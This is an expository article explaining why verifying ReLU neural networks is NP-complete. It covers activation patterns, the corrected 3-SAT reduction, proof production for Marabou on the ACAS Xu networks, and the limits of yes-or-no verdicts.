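# Why verifying neural networks is NP-complete, and why a safe-or-unsafe verdict is not enough to rank them

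## What a verifier is asked, and the complexity terms needed

Neural network verification uses computation to settle whether a trained network satisfies a stated rule on every input in a stated region. The idea comes from hardware and software engineering, where a proof that a design meets its specification can replace, or at least back up, a long run of tests. The interest comes mostly from safety-critical control, where engineers have trained networks to steer cars and to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Such a network learns from a finite set of examples, and its developers hope that it behaves sensibly on other inputs. It often does, but a slight change to an input can also produce a badly wrong output, and nobody can find such inputs by reading through thousands of weights.

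A verifier is a program that attempts the task. The question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. The answer is also only a yes or no, so a network that breaks the rule on one input in a billion gets the same verdict as one that breaks it on nearly every input.

### A network of ReLU units

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers in between are hidden layers. Each hidden unit multiplies every value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. One very widely used activation function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: max(0, x). It returns a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. In matrix form, if Vᵢ₋₁ is the column of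 values in one layer, the next hidden layer holds

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the matrix of weights, Bᵢ is the column of biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually takes a weighted sum and stops there, so outputs can be negative. Training chooses the weights and biases. By the time a verifier gets to work they are constants.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that first claimed NP-completeness for this problem, uses an example network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units, one output and no biases. The first hidden unit has weight 1 and holds max(0, x). The second has weight −1 and holds max(0, −x). The output is the first minus the second. For x = 3, the hidden units hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, they hold 0 and 2, and the output is −2. The output always equals the input,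 which is not obvious from either hidden unit alone. This kind of inspection is not possible in a network with hundreds of units, where each layer feeds the next.

### Properties and verdicts

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It holds if every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. An input in the region whose output breaks the condition is called a violation, or counterexample.

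The running example in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The region is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the condition is that the output must be at least 0. At the corner (1, 0), the weighted sums at the hidden units are 5 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. This violates the condition, and a single pass through the network is enough to show it.

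A verifier gives one of three verdicts: "holds" (no violation exists), "violated" (it found one) or "unknown". The last can mean that time ran out or that the verifier's method was too coarse to decide. Papers use SAT (satisfiable) for "violated" and UNSAT for "holds", because the formal question is whether a violation exists. Marzari and colleagues write P for the statement that an input lies in the region and Q for the opposite of the desired condition. They ask whether some x makes both P(x) and Q(N(x)) true, where N(x) is the network's output. "Satisfiable" means that such an x exists.

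A verifier is sound if its "holds" and "violated" answers are always correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "holds" or "violated". A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. A complete verifier may take too long to be practical, because completeness sets no limit on running time.

### Why testing does not settle the question

Verification differs from testing in what a clean result is worth. Consider a network with one input x, three hidden units and the output

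1000·max(0, x − 0.5) − 2000·max(0, x − 0.501) + 1000·max(0, x − 0.502).

Up to x = 0.5, all three units are 0, so the output is 0. The output rises to 1 at x = 0.501, falls back to 0 at 0.502, and stays there because the three terms cancel. Suppose the property is that the output stays at or below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. A tester who tries the 101 inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 gets 0 every time. Yet the property fails, because every x strictly between 0.5005 and 0.5015 violates it. These violations fill a thousandth of the region, so 100 random inputs would also miss them all about nine times in ten.

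A larger sample can support a statistical claim about how common violations are. But passed tests can't rule out violations unless they cover every possible input, which is rarely practical. A network with five input variables and only a thousand values for each has 10¹⁵ possible inputs. A tester who reports "holds" after 101 clean runs is therefore an unsound verifier. A tester who reports "violated" after finding a violation and "unknown" otherwise is sound but incomplete.

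### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much verification research uses the same 45 networks, which engineers built as an early prototype of ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on them. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units (300 in all), and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each of the 45 networks handles a different combination of the previous advice given to the aircraft and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically.

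The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning that the aircraft can keep its present course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved some properties one would expect of such a system, for example that a network always advises clear of conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

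The second property, φ2, has a region containing the situations in which the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. Its condition is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest of the five scores. Since the lowest score wins, the network may give other advice, as long as it doesn't rank "clear of conflict" last. A violation means that the network ranks every possible turn above carrying straight on, even though the intruder is distant and slow. This is a fault, though an unnecessary turn is less serious than a missed collision threat.

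### P, NP and 3-SAT

Complexity theory rates a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. For a verification question, those symbols describe the weights, the biases and the property. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions grow much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many steps to run in practice. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

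The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. It concerns formulas such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

Each bracket is a clause that joins three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here a = true, b = false, c = true works, because the first clause contains a, the second contains c, and the third contains "not b". If c is false instead, the second clause fails. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but each extra variable doubles the number. With 100 variables, there are too many to try them all.

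Checking a proposed choice, by contrast, takes one pass through the formula. Satisfiability is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP.) The definition doesn't require such evidence for "no" answers. A satisfying choice quickly proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short for proving that a formula is unsatisfiable.

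It therefore matters whether we ask if a violation exists or if none exists. The first question is the NP form, so "yes" corresponds to the verdict "violated".

### Reductions

Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, because one can translate the instance of A and solve the result.

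A simple case is the reduction from formulas with longer clauses to 3-SAT. Take a clause with four literals, (p or q or r or s), and replace it with two clauses that share a new variable z:

(p or q or z) and (not z or r or s).

If p or q is true, setting z to false satisfies both new clauses. If r or s is true, setting z to true also satisfies both. If all four are false, the first clause requires z to be true, which makes the second clause false. So the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. Longer clauses need more new variables of the same kind, but the new formula is at most about three times as long as the old one.

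A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, and the reduction above extends this result to 3-SAT. Reductions can be chained, so reducing 3-SAT to a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard.

A proof that verification is NP-hard has to start from an arbitrary 3-SAT formula and build a network and a property whose verdict shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Translating in the other direction, from verification questions into 3-SAT, would show only that verification is no harder than 3-SAT, so verification could still be easy.

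### What "worst case" commits one to

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, meaning the slowest instances of each size. No algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. A verifier that is sound and complete for all ReLU networks must therefore exceed any given polynomial time limit on some of them, unless P = NP.

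Whether P = NP is still an open question as of early December 2026 (Fortnow, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Most specialists expect the answer to be no. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic analogue of that statement.

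Many researchers used to accept the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow's account, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial factor times 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). That is less than exponential but still more than any polynomial, so NP-completeness results are unaffected, but they are no longer grounds for concluding that a problem takes exponential time. The speed-up doesn't automatically carry over to other problems in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears. A translation of verification would have to spell out the network's arithmetic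 bit by bit, and may well have the same problem.

Worst-case complexity also doesn't determine how hard any particular instance is. For one network and one property, the correct verdict is fixed, and a program that simply prints it finishes at once. Asking how the running time grows makes sense only for an unlimited family of ever larger instances, so NP-completeness implies nothing about how long φ2 takes to check on any of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Restricted families can also be easy. For example, satisfiability is in P if every clause has at most two literals instead of three.

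Fortnow makes the same point about the open question of whether P = NP. P might equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use, and programs can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. Satisfiability solvers, the usual example, routinely handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case, for the reason given above, but found that on the ACAS Xu networks the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLU units, which cut the number of possibilities by an order of magnitude or more.

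## Why a violation is easy to confirm and hard to find

The weighted sums in a ReLU network are linear, and so are the constraints in most properties that researchers verify. If a network consisted only of weighted sums, checking such a property would mean solving a linear program, which is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or of maximising a linear quantity subject to them. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the added difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs.

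### One bend per unit

Linear programs are tractable largely because their solutions form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two solutions is also a solution. A ReLU breaks this convexity because the pairs (s, y) with y = max(0, s) form a bent line, which contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5). A search that keeps improving a linear quantity can't get stuck short of the best value on a convex set, but it can with ReLUs. For example, the three-unit network outputs 0 except for a narrow spike between x = 0.5 and x = 0.502. If a search for a high output starts at x = 0.2, the output is flat on both sides, so the slope doesn't indicate which way to move.

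On either side of its bend, though, a ReLU unit is linear. Write s for the unit's weighted sum and y for the value it passes on. Then one of two descriptions applies:

- on: s ≥ 0 and y = s
- off: s ≤ 0 and y = 0

At s = 0 both cases apply, and both give y = 0. An activation pattern records whether each ReLU unit in the network is on or off. Once the pattern is fixed, each unit obeys a linear equation, and the inequalities restrict the input to the part of the region where the pattern applies. The whole network is a linear function on that part, so a linear program can check the property there.

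The spike network has three units, which switch on at x = 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502, so it has 2³ = 8 patterns. The property again limits the output to 0.5 for x from 0 to 1.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Inputs with this pattern | Output there | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | off | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.501 | 1000x − 500 | 1 |
| on | on | off | 0.501 ≤ x ≤ 0.502 | 502 − 1000x | 1 |
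| on | on | on | 0.502 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | off | none | – | – |
| off | on | on | none | – | – |
| off | off | on | none | – | – |
| on | off | on | none | – | – |

Each row is one linear program, which maximises the output over the inputs with that pattern. The maximum exceeds 0.5 in two rows, so the verdict is "violated", and x = 0.501 is a violation. If every maximum had been 0.5 or less, the eight programs would have proved that the property holds.

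Half the patterns are empty here because a single input crosses the three thresholds in order. With one input and k units in one hidden layer, the thresholds cut the line into at most k + 1 intervals. But if k inputs each feed their own ReLU unit, each unit can be on or off independently, so all 2^k patterns occur. The 300 ReLU units of an ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible patterns. Many of them may be empty, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

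The obvious method is to give a general-purpose solver the two cases for each unit and have it enumerate the combinations. Katz and colleagues report that the exponential growth then occurs in practice as well as in theory, so the method works only for very small networks. But nobody has proved that a verifier must check all 2^k patterns one by one, and practical verifiers rule out large groups of them at once with a search called branch and bound. It computes limits on the output over a whole region, and splits the region or a ReLU unit into cases only when those limits don't settle the question.

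### Guessing the pattern instead of the input

To prove that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the violation itself as evidence for a "yes" answer. Their procedure guesses an input, runs it through the network, and checks whether it lies in the region and breaks the condition.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Running the network takes polynomial time in the size of the network and the length of the input, but the argument doesn't limit that length, and inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits. If the number of digits needed to write down a violation doubled with each layer, a network with 50 layers could require an input with about 10¹⁵ digits, and reading it would take exponential time. They doubted only the proof, not the theorem, and noted that a later, extended version of the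 Reluplex paper has the same flaw. The flaw doesn't matter when confirming a violation on a real computer, where inputs have a fixed format, but the theorem concerns exact arithmetic on real numbers.

Their repair is to guess the activation pattern. For a network with k ReLU units the evidence is a string of k bits, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so its length is never a problem. To check a string, a computer writes down a linear program whose variables are the inputs and the values of all the units. The constraints are the inequalities that define the region, the inequalities that the output of a violation must satisfy, the weighted sum for each output, and the "on" or "off" description of each ReLU unit, as the string dictates. The program's size is proportional to that of the network and the property, and a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether it has a solution. (If a violation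 has to satisfy a strict inequality, such as an output above 0.5, the computer can maximise the output and compare, as in the table.)

This check gives the right answer. Any solution of the linear program contains a violation, because its unit values are the ones the network computes from its inputs. Conversely, if some input x is a violation, running the network on x gives a string with 1 for each unit whose weighted sum is at least 0 and 0 for each of the others. The linear program for that string has a solution, consisting of x and the unit values the network computes from it. A violation therefore exists exactly when some string of k bits passes the check, which puts the problem in NP. The same proof works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, with each unit's bit replaced by a guess at which piece applies.

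The repair also closes the original gap, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Roughly, this is because we can look for the optimum at a corner, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine every variable, and solving those equations gives fractions of moderate length. So if a network has a violation, it has one short enough to write down, and the evidence that Katz and colleagues proposed is valid. Sälzer and Lange had written in an earlier version of their paper that they knew of no argument for such a bound.

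When the region limits every input, verification can instead be translated into mixed-integer linear programming, a known NP-complete problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable z that is 0 when the unit is on and 1 when it is off, and extra inequalities force the unit's value to match. These inequalities need a number M, fixed in advance, that the unit's weighted sum can never exceed in size, and such a number is sure to exist only if every input is limited. Regions used in practice nearly always meet this condition, but the theorem also covers regions that extend to infinity, and for those the translation fails.

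### Networks with few ReLU units

A network with few ReLU units is easy to verify because only the pattern has to be guessed. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time for any family of networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. With at most ten, a verifier solves at most 1,024 linear programs. More inputs, weights with more digits or more inequalities in the property make each program larger but don't increase the number of programs. Verification still takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units grows like the logarithm of the problem's size n, because 2^(log₂ n) is n.

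The corollary is of limited practical use because its constant doubles with each unit. Twenty units give about a million linear programs, and forty give about a trillion. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). This could at most speed up the check of each pattern, and it does not reduce the number of patterns.

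Only units that can switch between on and off within the region add to the number of patterns to check. If a unit's weighted sum stays positive for every input in the region, the unit is always on and its state doesn't need to be guessed. A network with 300 ReLU units, of which only 15 can switch, has at most 32,768 patterns to check. Small regions tend to leave fewer units undecided, and some verification work before Reluplex considered only regions so small that every unit was fixed. This makes the problem convex, but Katz and colleagues point out that it verifies only an approximation of the desired property.

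### The missing short proof of "holds"

A reduction from 3-SAT proves the other half of the theorem, that the problem is NP-hard, so "is there a violation?" is NP-complete. The opposite question, "does the property hold?", is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and here that evidence is a violation. Any algorithm that answers one question also answers the other, with "yes" and "no" swapped, but the two answers differ in the evidence the algorithm can give for them.

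One input is enough to prove a "violated" verdict, whether it came from a careful search or a lucky guess. A "holds" verdict covers every input in the region, or equivalently every activation pattern, and finding no violation in one pattern doesn't rule out violations in the others. Some "holds" verdicts do have short proofs. If crude bounds already show that the output stays far from the forbidden values, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. But nobody knows a form of proof that is short for every property that holds. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) observes that finding one would amount to proving NP = coNP, a major open problem. Nobody has shown that such a form of proof is impossible either, which would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP.

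Proof length also sets a minimum running time. The complete record of a correct verifier's run is a proof of its verdict, since anyone can check it by repeating the steps. If the shortest proof that a property holds is very long, every sound verifier needs at least roughly that many steps to conclude that it holds.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A user can confirm a violation without trusting the verifier that found it, but has to trust the verifier when the verdict is "holds". Verifiers are large programs, tuned for speed, that repeat rounded calculations many times. Even complete verifiers have bugs and imprecision that an attacker could exploit, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), and proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof of each "holds" verdict for a much simpler program to check.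 Only the checker then needs to be proved correct, an advantage described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

Isac and colleagues built this into Marabou, a verifier that solves linear programs and splits on ReLU units where necessary. They explain the method on a network with two inputs and two ReLU units in sequence. The first unit has weighted sum b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and value f₁. The second has weighted sum b₂ = −2f₁ and value f₂, which is also the output. The region is 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof that it cannot is a tree of cases:

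- The first unit is off. Then b₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so b₁ ≥ 1.
- The first unit is on and the second is off. Then the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- Both units are on. Then b₂ ≥ 0, but b₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

Three cases cover all four patterns, because the first contradiction arises whatever the second unit does. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, has its own short proof. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever a linear program of this kind has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations can't hold within the bounds. In the last case, that sum is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Given the bounds, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't equal 0. The proof at the leaf is the list of multipliers that produces this equation, one for each equation in the program. A checker adds up the weighted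 equations, inserts the bounds and checks the sign. It also confirms that each split covers both the "on" and the "off" case.

To test the method, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, 180 questions in all. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of them, and those proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the proofs. It rejected 77 leaves in the other 16, 55 of them from a single question that may have contained numbers so small that rounding distorted them. They then passed the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right even though some of the proofs were flawed.

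Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. But the researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds because the proof system did not yet support them. Marabou also simplified each question before it began recording a proof, so the checker would miss any error in that step.

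*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that a program can check them without rounding. The checker that Isac and colleagues wrote was an ordinary program that users had to trust. Researchers have since written one in a language that let them both run it and prove it correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

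The size of the proofs is harder to fix. The 113 proofs average about 13,000 leaves each. An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations before simplification, one for each hidden unit and output, so an average proof could contain about four million multipliers, though many may be zero. A violation of the same property consists of five numbers. Still, 13,000 leaves is tiny compared with 2³⁰⁰ patterns, because a single contradiction can rule out a huge number of patterns.

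The search may tighten the bounds on its variables thousands of times. Isac and colleagues save space by keeping only one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, instead of a proof for each step. Some deductions about ReLU units don't fit this format and go into the proof tree as lemmas. A lemma proved at one point in the tree remains valid in all the branches below it, as *PICID* (2025) explains, so the proof needs to establish it only once. But the tree copies the verifier's search, and every additional split lengthens it. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

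## The reduction from 3-SAT that proves the problem hard

Katz and colleagues proposed a reduction from 3-SAT to verification, and Sälzer and Lange corrected it. The reduction turns a formula into a network with one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network evaluates the formula on those inputs, and the property to verify is that the result is never "true". A violation is then a satisfying assignment, so the property is violated exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

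The example formula in their paper has four variables and three clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

A clause is false only if all three of its literals are false. This fixes three of the four variables, so each clause rules out two of the 16 assignments. No two clauses rule out the same assignment, so the three clauses rule out six and the other ten satisfy the formula.

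### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

Katz and colleagues built the network from small parts that they called gadgets. Each gadget reproduces a logical operation as long as its inputs are 0 or 1:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- and(y₁, ..., yₘ) = y₁ + ... + yₘ

The "not" gadget is a weighted sum with weight −1 and bias 1, so it needs no ReLU. The "or" gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 otherwise. It needs the ReLU because a plain sum a + b + c would be 1, 2 or 3 for a true clause, depending on how many literals are true, and a clause with three true literals could then make up for two clauses with none.

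The "and" gadget adds the outputs of the "or" gadgets. The sum equals the number of clauses m exactly when every clause is true, so the property to check is whether the sum can reach m. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes that uses the same formula, describes the network as adding up the truth values of the clauses. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the literals of the second clause are all 0, so its "or" gadget outputs 0 and the sum is 2. On (1, 1, 1, 0), all three "or" gadgets output 1 and the sum is 3.

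Only some literals pass through a "not" gadget, so the construction keeps the layers aligned by adding identity units, which pass a value on unchanged. These are not ReLU units, and one could object that ordinary networks don't mix the two kinds. Sälzer and Lange replace each identity unit with a pair of ReLU units that hold ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the weighted sum. The next layer subtracts the second from the first to recover s, as in the two-unit network whose output always equals its input. This replacement at most doubles the number of units, so the hardness result also covers networks that use only ReLUs.

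### Forcing real inputs to be 0 or 1

The gadgets work for inputs of 0 and 1, but a network accepts any real number. Suppose every input is ½. Then every literal is also ½, because not(½) = ½, and the literals of each clause add up to 1.5. Every "or" gadget outputs 1, and the total is m. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one, so the verdict would always be "violated" unless the reduction excluded such inputs.

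Linear inequalities can't restrict an input to exactly 0 or 1, because they define a convex region, and a convex region that contains 0 and 1 also contains ½. The network therefore has to compute a signal that shows whether an input is 0 or 1, and the property has to test that signal along with the total.

Katz and colleagues used the following gadget, where ε is a small positive number:

bool_ε(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1).

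They restricted x to the range from 0 to 1 and accepted an input only if the gadget's output lay between 0 and ε. They claimed that this happens exactly when x is within ε of 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, the gadget gives these values:

| x | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bool_ε(x) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The claim fails at x = 2ε = 0.2. Both ReLUs are off there, so the output is 0, which lies in the accepted range. Sälzer and Lange give this counterexample and add that for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 produces an output between 0 and ε. The test therefore accepts every value in that interval, including ½ for every variable, so the original translation turns every formula, satisfiable or not, into a property that is violated.

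The gadget does distinguish 0 and 1 from the values in between, because its output is largest at the two ends. The mistake is accepting small outputs. Katz and colleagues later published a repair that keeps the gadget but accepts only outputs between ε/2 and ε, which forces x to lie within ε/2 of 0 or 1. Because the inputs are then only approximately 0 or 1, a violation requires a total of at least m(1 − ε/2) instead of exactly m. A false clause contributes at most 3ε/2, so if ε is less than 2/(m + 3), the total stays below this threshold whenever a clause is false. For the example formula, any ε below ⅓ is small enough.

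Sälzer and Lange change the gadget instead:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

For each input x, the gadget uses two ReLUs to compute the distance from x to ½, then subtracts ½. The result is −x when x is below ½ and x − 1 otherwise, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The test accepts an input only if the result is exactly 0. It therefore accepts 0 and 1 and no other real number, so the region doesn't need to limit the inputs.

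The network uses this gadget to compute an output zᵢ = bool(xᵢ) for each variable, and it has one more output for the total. A violation is an input for which every zᵢ is 0 and the total is m. These inputs are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments, written as zeros and ones. Building the network takes polynomial time, since it needs only a few units for each variable and clause. Verification is therefore NP-hard, and because a guessed activation pattern can be checked in polynomial time, it is NP-complete.

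Another published proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), has a similar problem with real numbers. According to Sälzer and Lange, it represents truth values by the sign of a number, but adding the same amount to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1. As a result, some real inputs pass the test without corresponding to any satisfying assignment.

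### One hidden layer is enough

The network described so far has several layers and many outputs. Sälzer and Lange compress it into a network with one hidden layer and one output. They first merge the "not" and "or" gadgets. Since 1 − x is itself a weighted sum, a ReLU unit can take it in directly, and a single unit per clause can compute ReLU(1 − L), where L is the sum of the clause's three literals. On inputs of 0 and 1, this unit holds 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. They also connect the ReLU units of the bool gadgets straight to the output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

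y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − Lⱼ),

where Lⱼ contains xᵢ for each variable that appears plainly in clause j and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. The region is the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that y stays below n/2.

The example formula needs 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hidden units. Eight of them measure how far the four inputs are from ½. The other three belong to the clauses:

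- clause 1: ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
- clause 2: ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- clause 3: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The second expression comes from 1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂), and the third simplifies in the same way. Since n/2 = 2, a violation is an input for which y reaches 2.

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of the eight variable units | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
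| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (1, 0.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input (1, 1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula and is a violation. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) fails the second clause, which lowers its score by 1. The all-halves input, which is a counterexample to the original construction, satisfies all three clause units but scores 0 on the variable units.

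The output y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. To prove this, suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula, and set each input to 1 if its variable is true and 0 if it is false. Each input is then ½ away from ½, so the variable units add up to n/2. Every clause has at least one true literal, so Lⱼ is at least 1 and the clause unit is 0. The clause units therefore subtract nothing, and y = n/2.

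Now suppose that y = n/2 at some point in the cube. Each input is within ½ of ½, so the variable units add up to at most n/2, and the clause units can only lower the output. The variable units must therefore add up to exactly n/2, which makes every input 0 or 1, and every clause unit must be 0, which makes every Lⱼ at least 1. Since Lⱼ is the sum of its clause's literals, each of which is 0 or 1, every clause has a true literal. So the inputs, read as truth values, satisfy the formula.

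Unlike the version with a separate output for each variable, this argument depends on the limits on the inputs. An input of 3, which is outside the cube, would contribute 2.5 instead of ½ and could hide a failure elsewhere. Within the cube, the violations match the satisfying assignments one to one, which matters when the task is to count violations. The example therefore has exactly ten violations.

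### Room for rounding

An unsatisfiable formula keeps y well below n/2, so the hardness does not depend on testing for exact equality, even though the violations in this construction are isolated points. Suppose we take any input in the cube and round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, moving it a distance δᵢ. At the original input, the variable units add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the δᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rounded assignment makes some clause false. Before rounding, each literal in that clause had a value equal to its variable's δ, so the clause unit is at least 1 minus those three δs. The variable units lose at least the same three δs, so the total loss is at least 1, provided that the clause has three different variables.

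So y either reaches n/2 somewhere in the cube or never exceeds n/2 − 1. The property could equally require y to be at most n/2 − ½, which leaves a margin of ½ on both sides for rounding errors. The point (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) then also violates the example property, since its output of 1.6 exceeds 1.5. Rounding the point's coordinates gives the satisfying assignment (1, 1, 1, 0).

The margin doesn't make a violation easier to find. Suppose a search starts at (1, 0, 1, 0), where y = 1, and raises x₁. The output stays at 1 until x₁ passes ½, because the clause unit's gains cancel the variable units' losses. It then rises to 2, a violation, at x₁ = 1. Because the output is flat at first, a search that follows the slope isn't guided toward this violation.

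### Where the difficulty sits

The eleven units of the example have 2¹¹ = 2,048 activation patterns, but a verifier that used the network's structure would need only 16 linear programs. It wouldn't have to split the clause units into "on" and "off" cases, because they appear in y with a minus sign. A linear program can replace each clause unit with a variable t, subject to t ≥ 0 and t ≥ 1 − L. Maximising y makes t as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, 1 − L), the value of the ReLU.

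The variable units can't be treated this way, because they have a plus sign in y and t could then increase without limit in the program. For each variable, one unit is on when xᵢ is below ½ and the other when it is above, so choosing their states means guessing whether the variable is true or false. This leaves 2ⁿ cases, as many as the assignments a naive search for a solution of the formula would try.

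Another theorem of Sälzer and Lange leads to the same conclusion. They remove the ReLUs from the clauses and give each clause its own output, the plain sum of its literals. A violation requires each sum to be at least 1 and every input to be 0 or 1. The only ReLUs left are in the bool gadgets, and each has a single input with a non-zero weight, but the problem remains NP-hard. The hardness therefore does not require ReLU units that combine their inputs in complicated ways.

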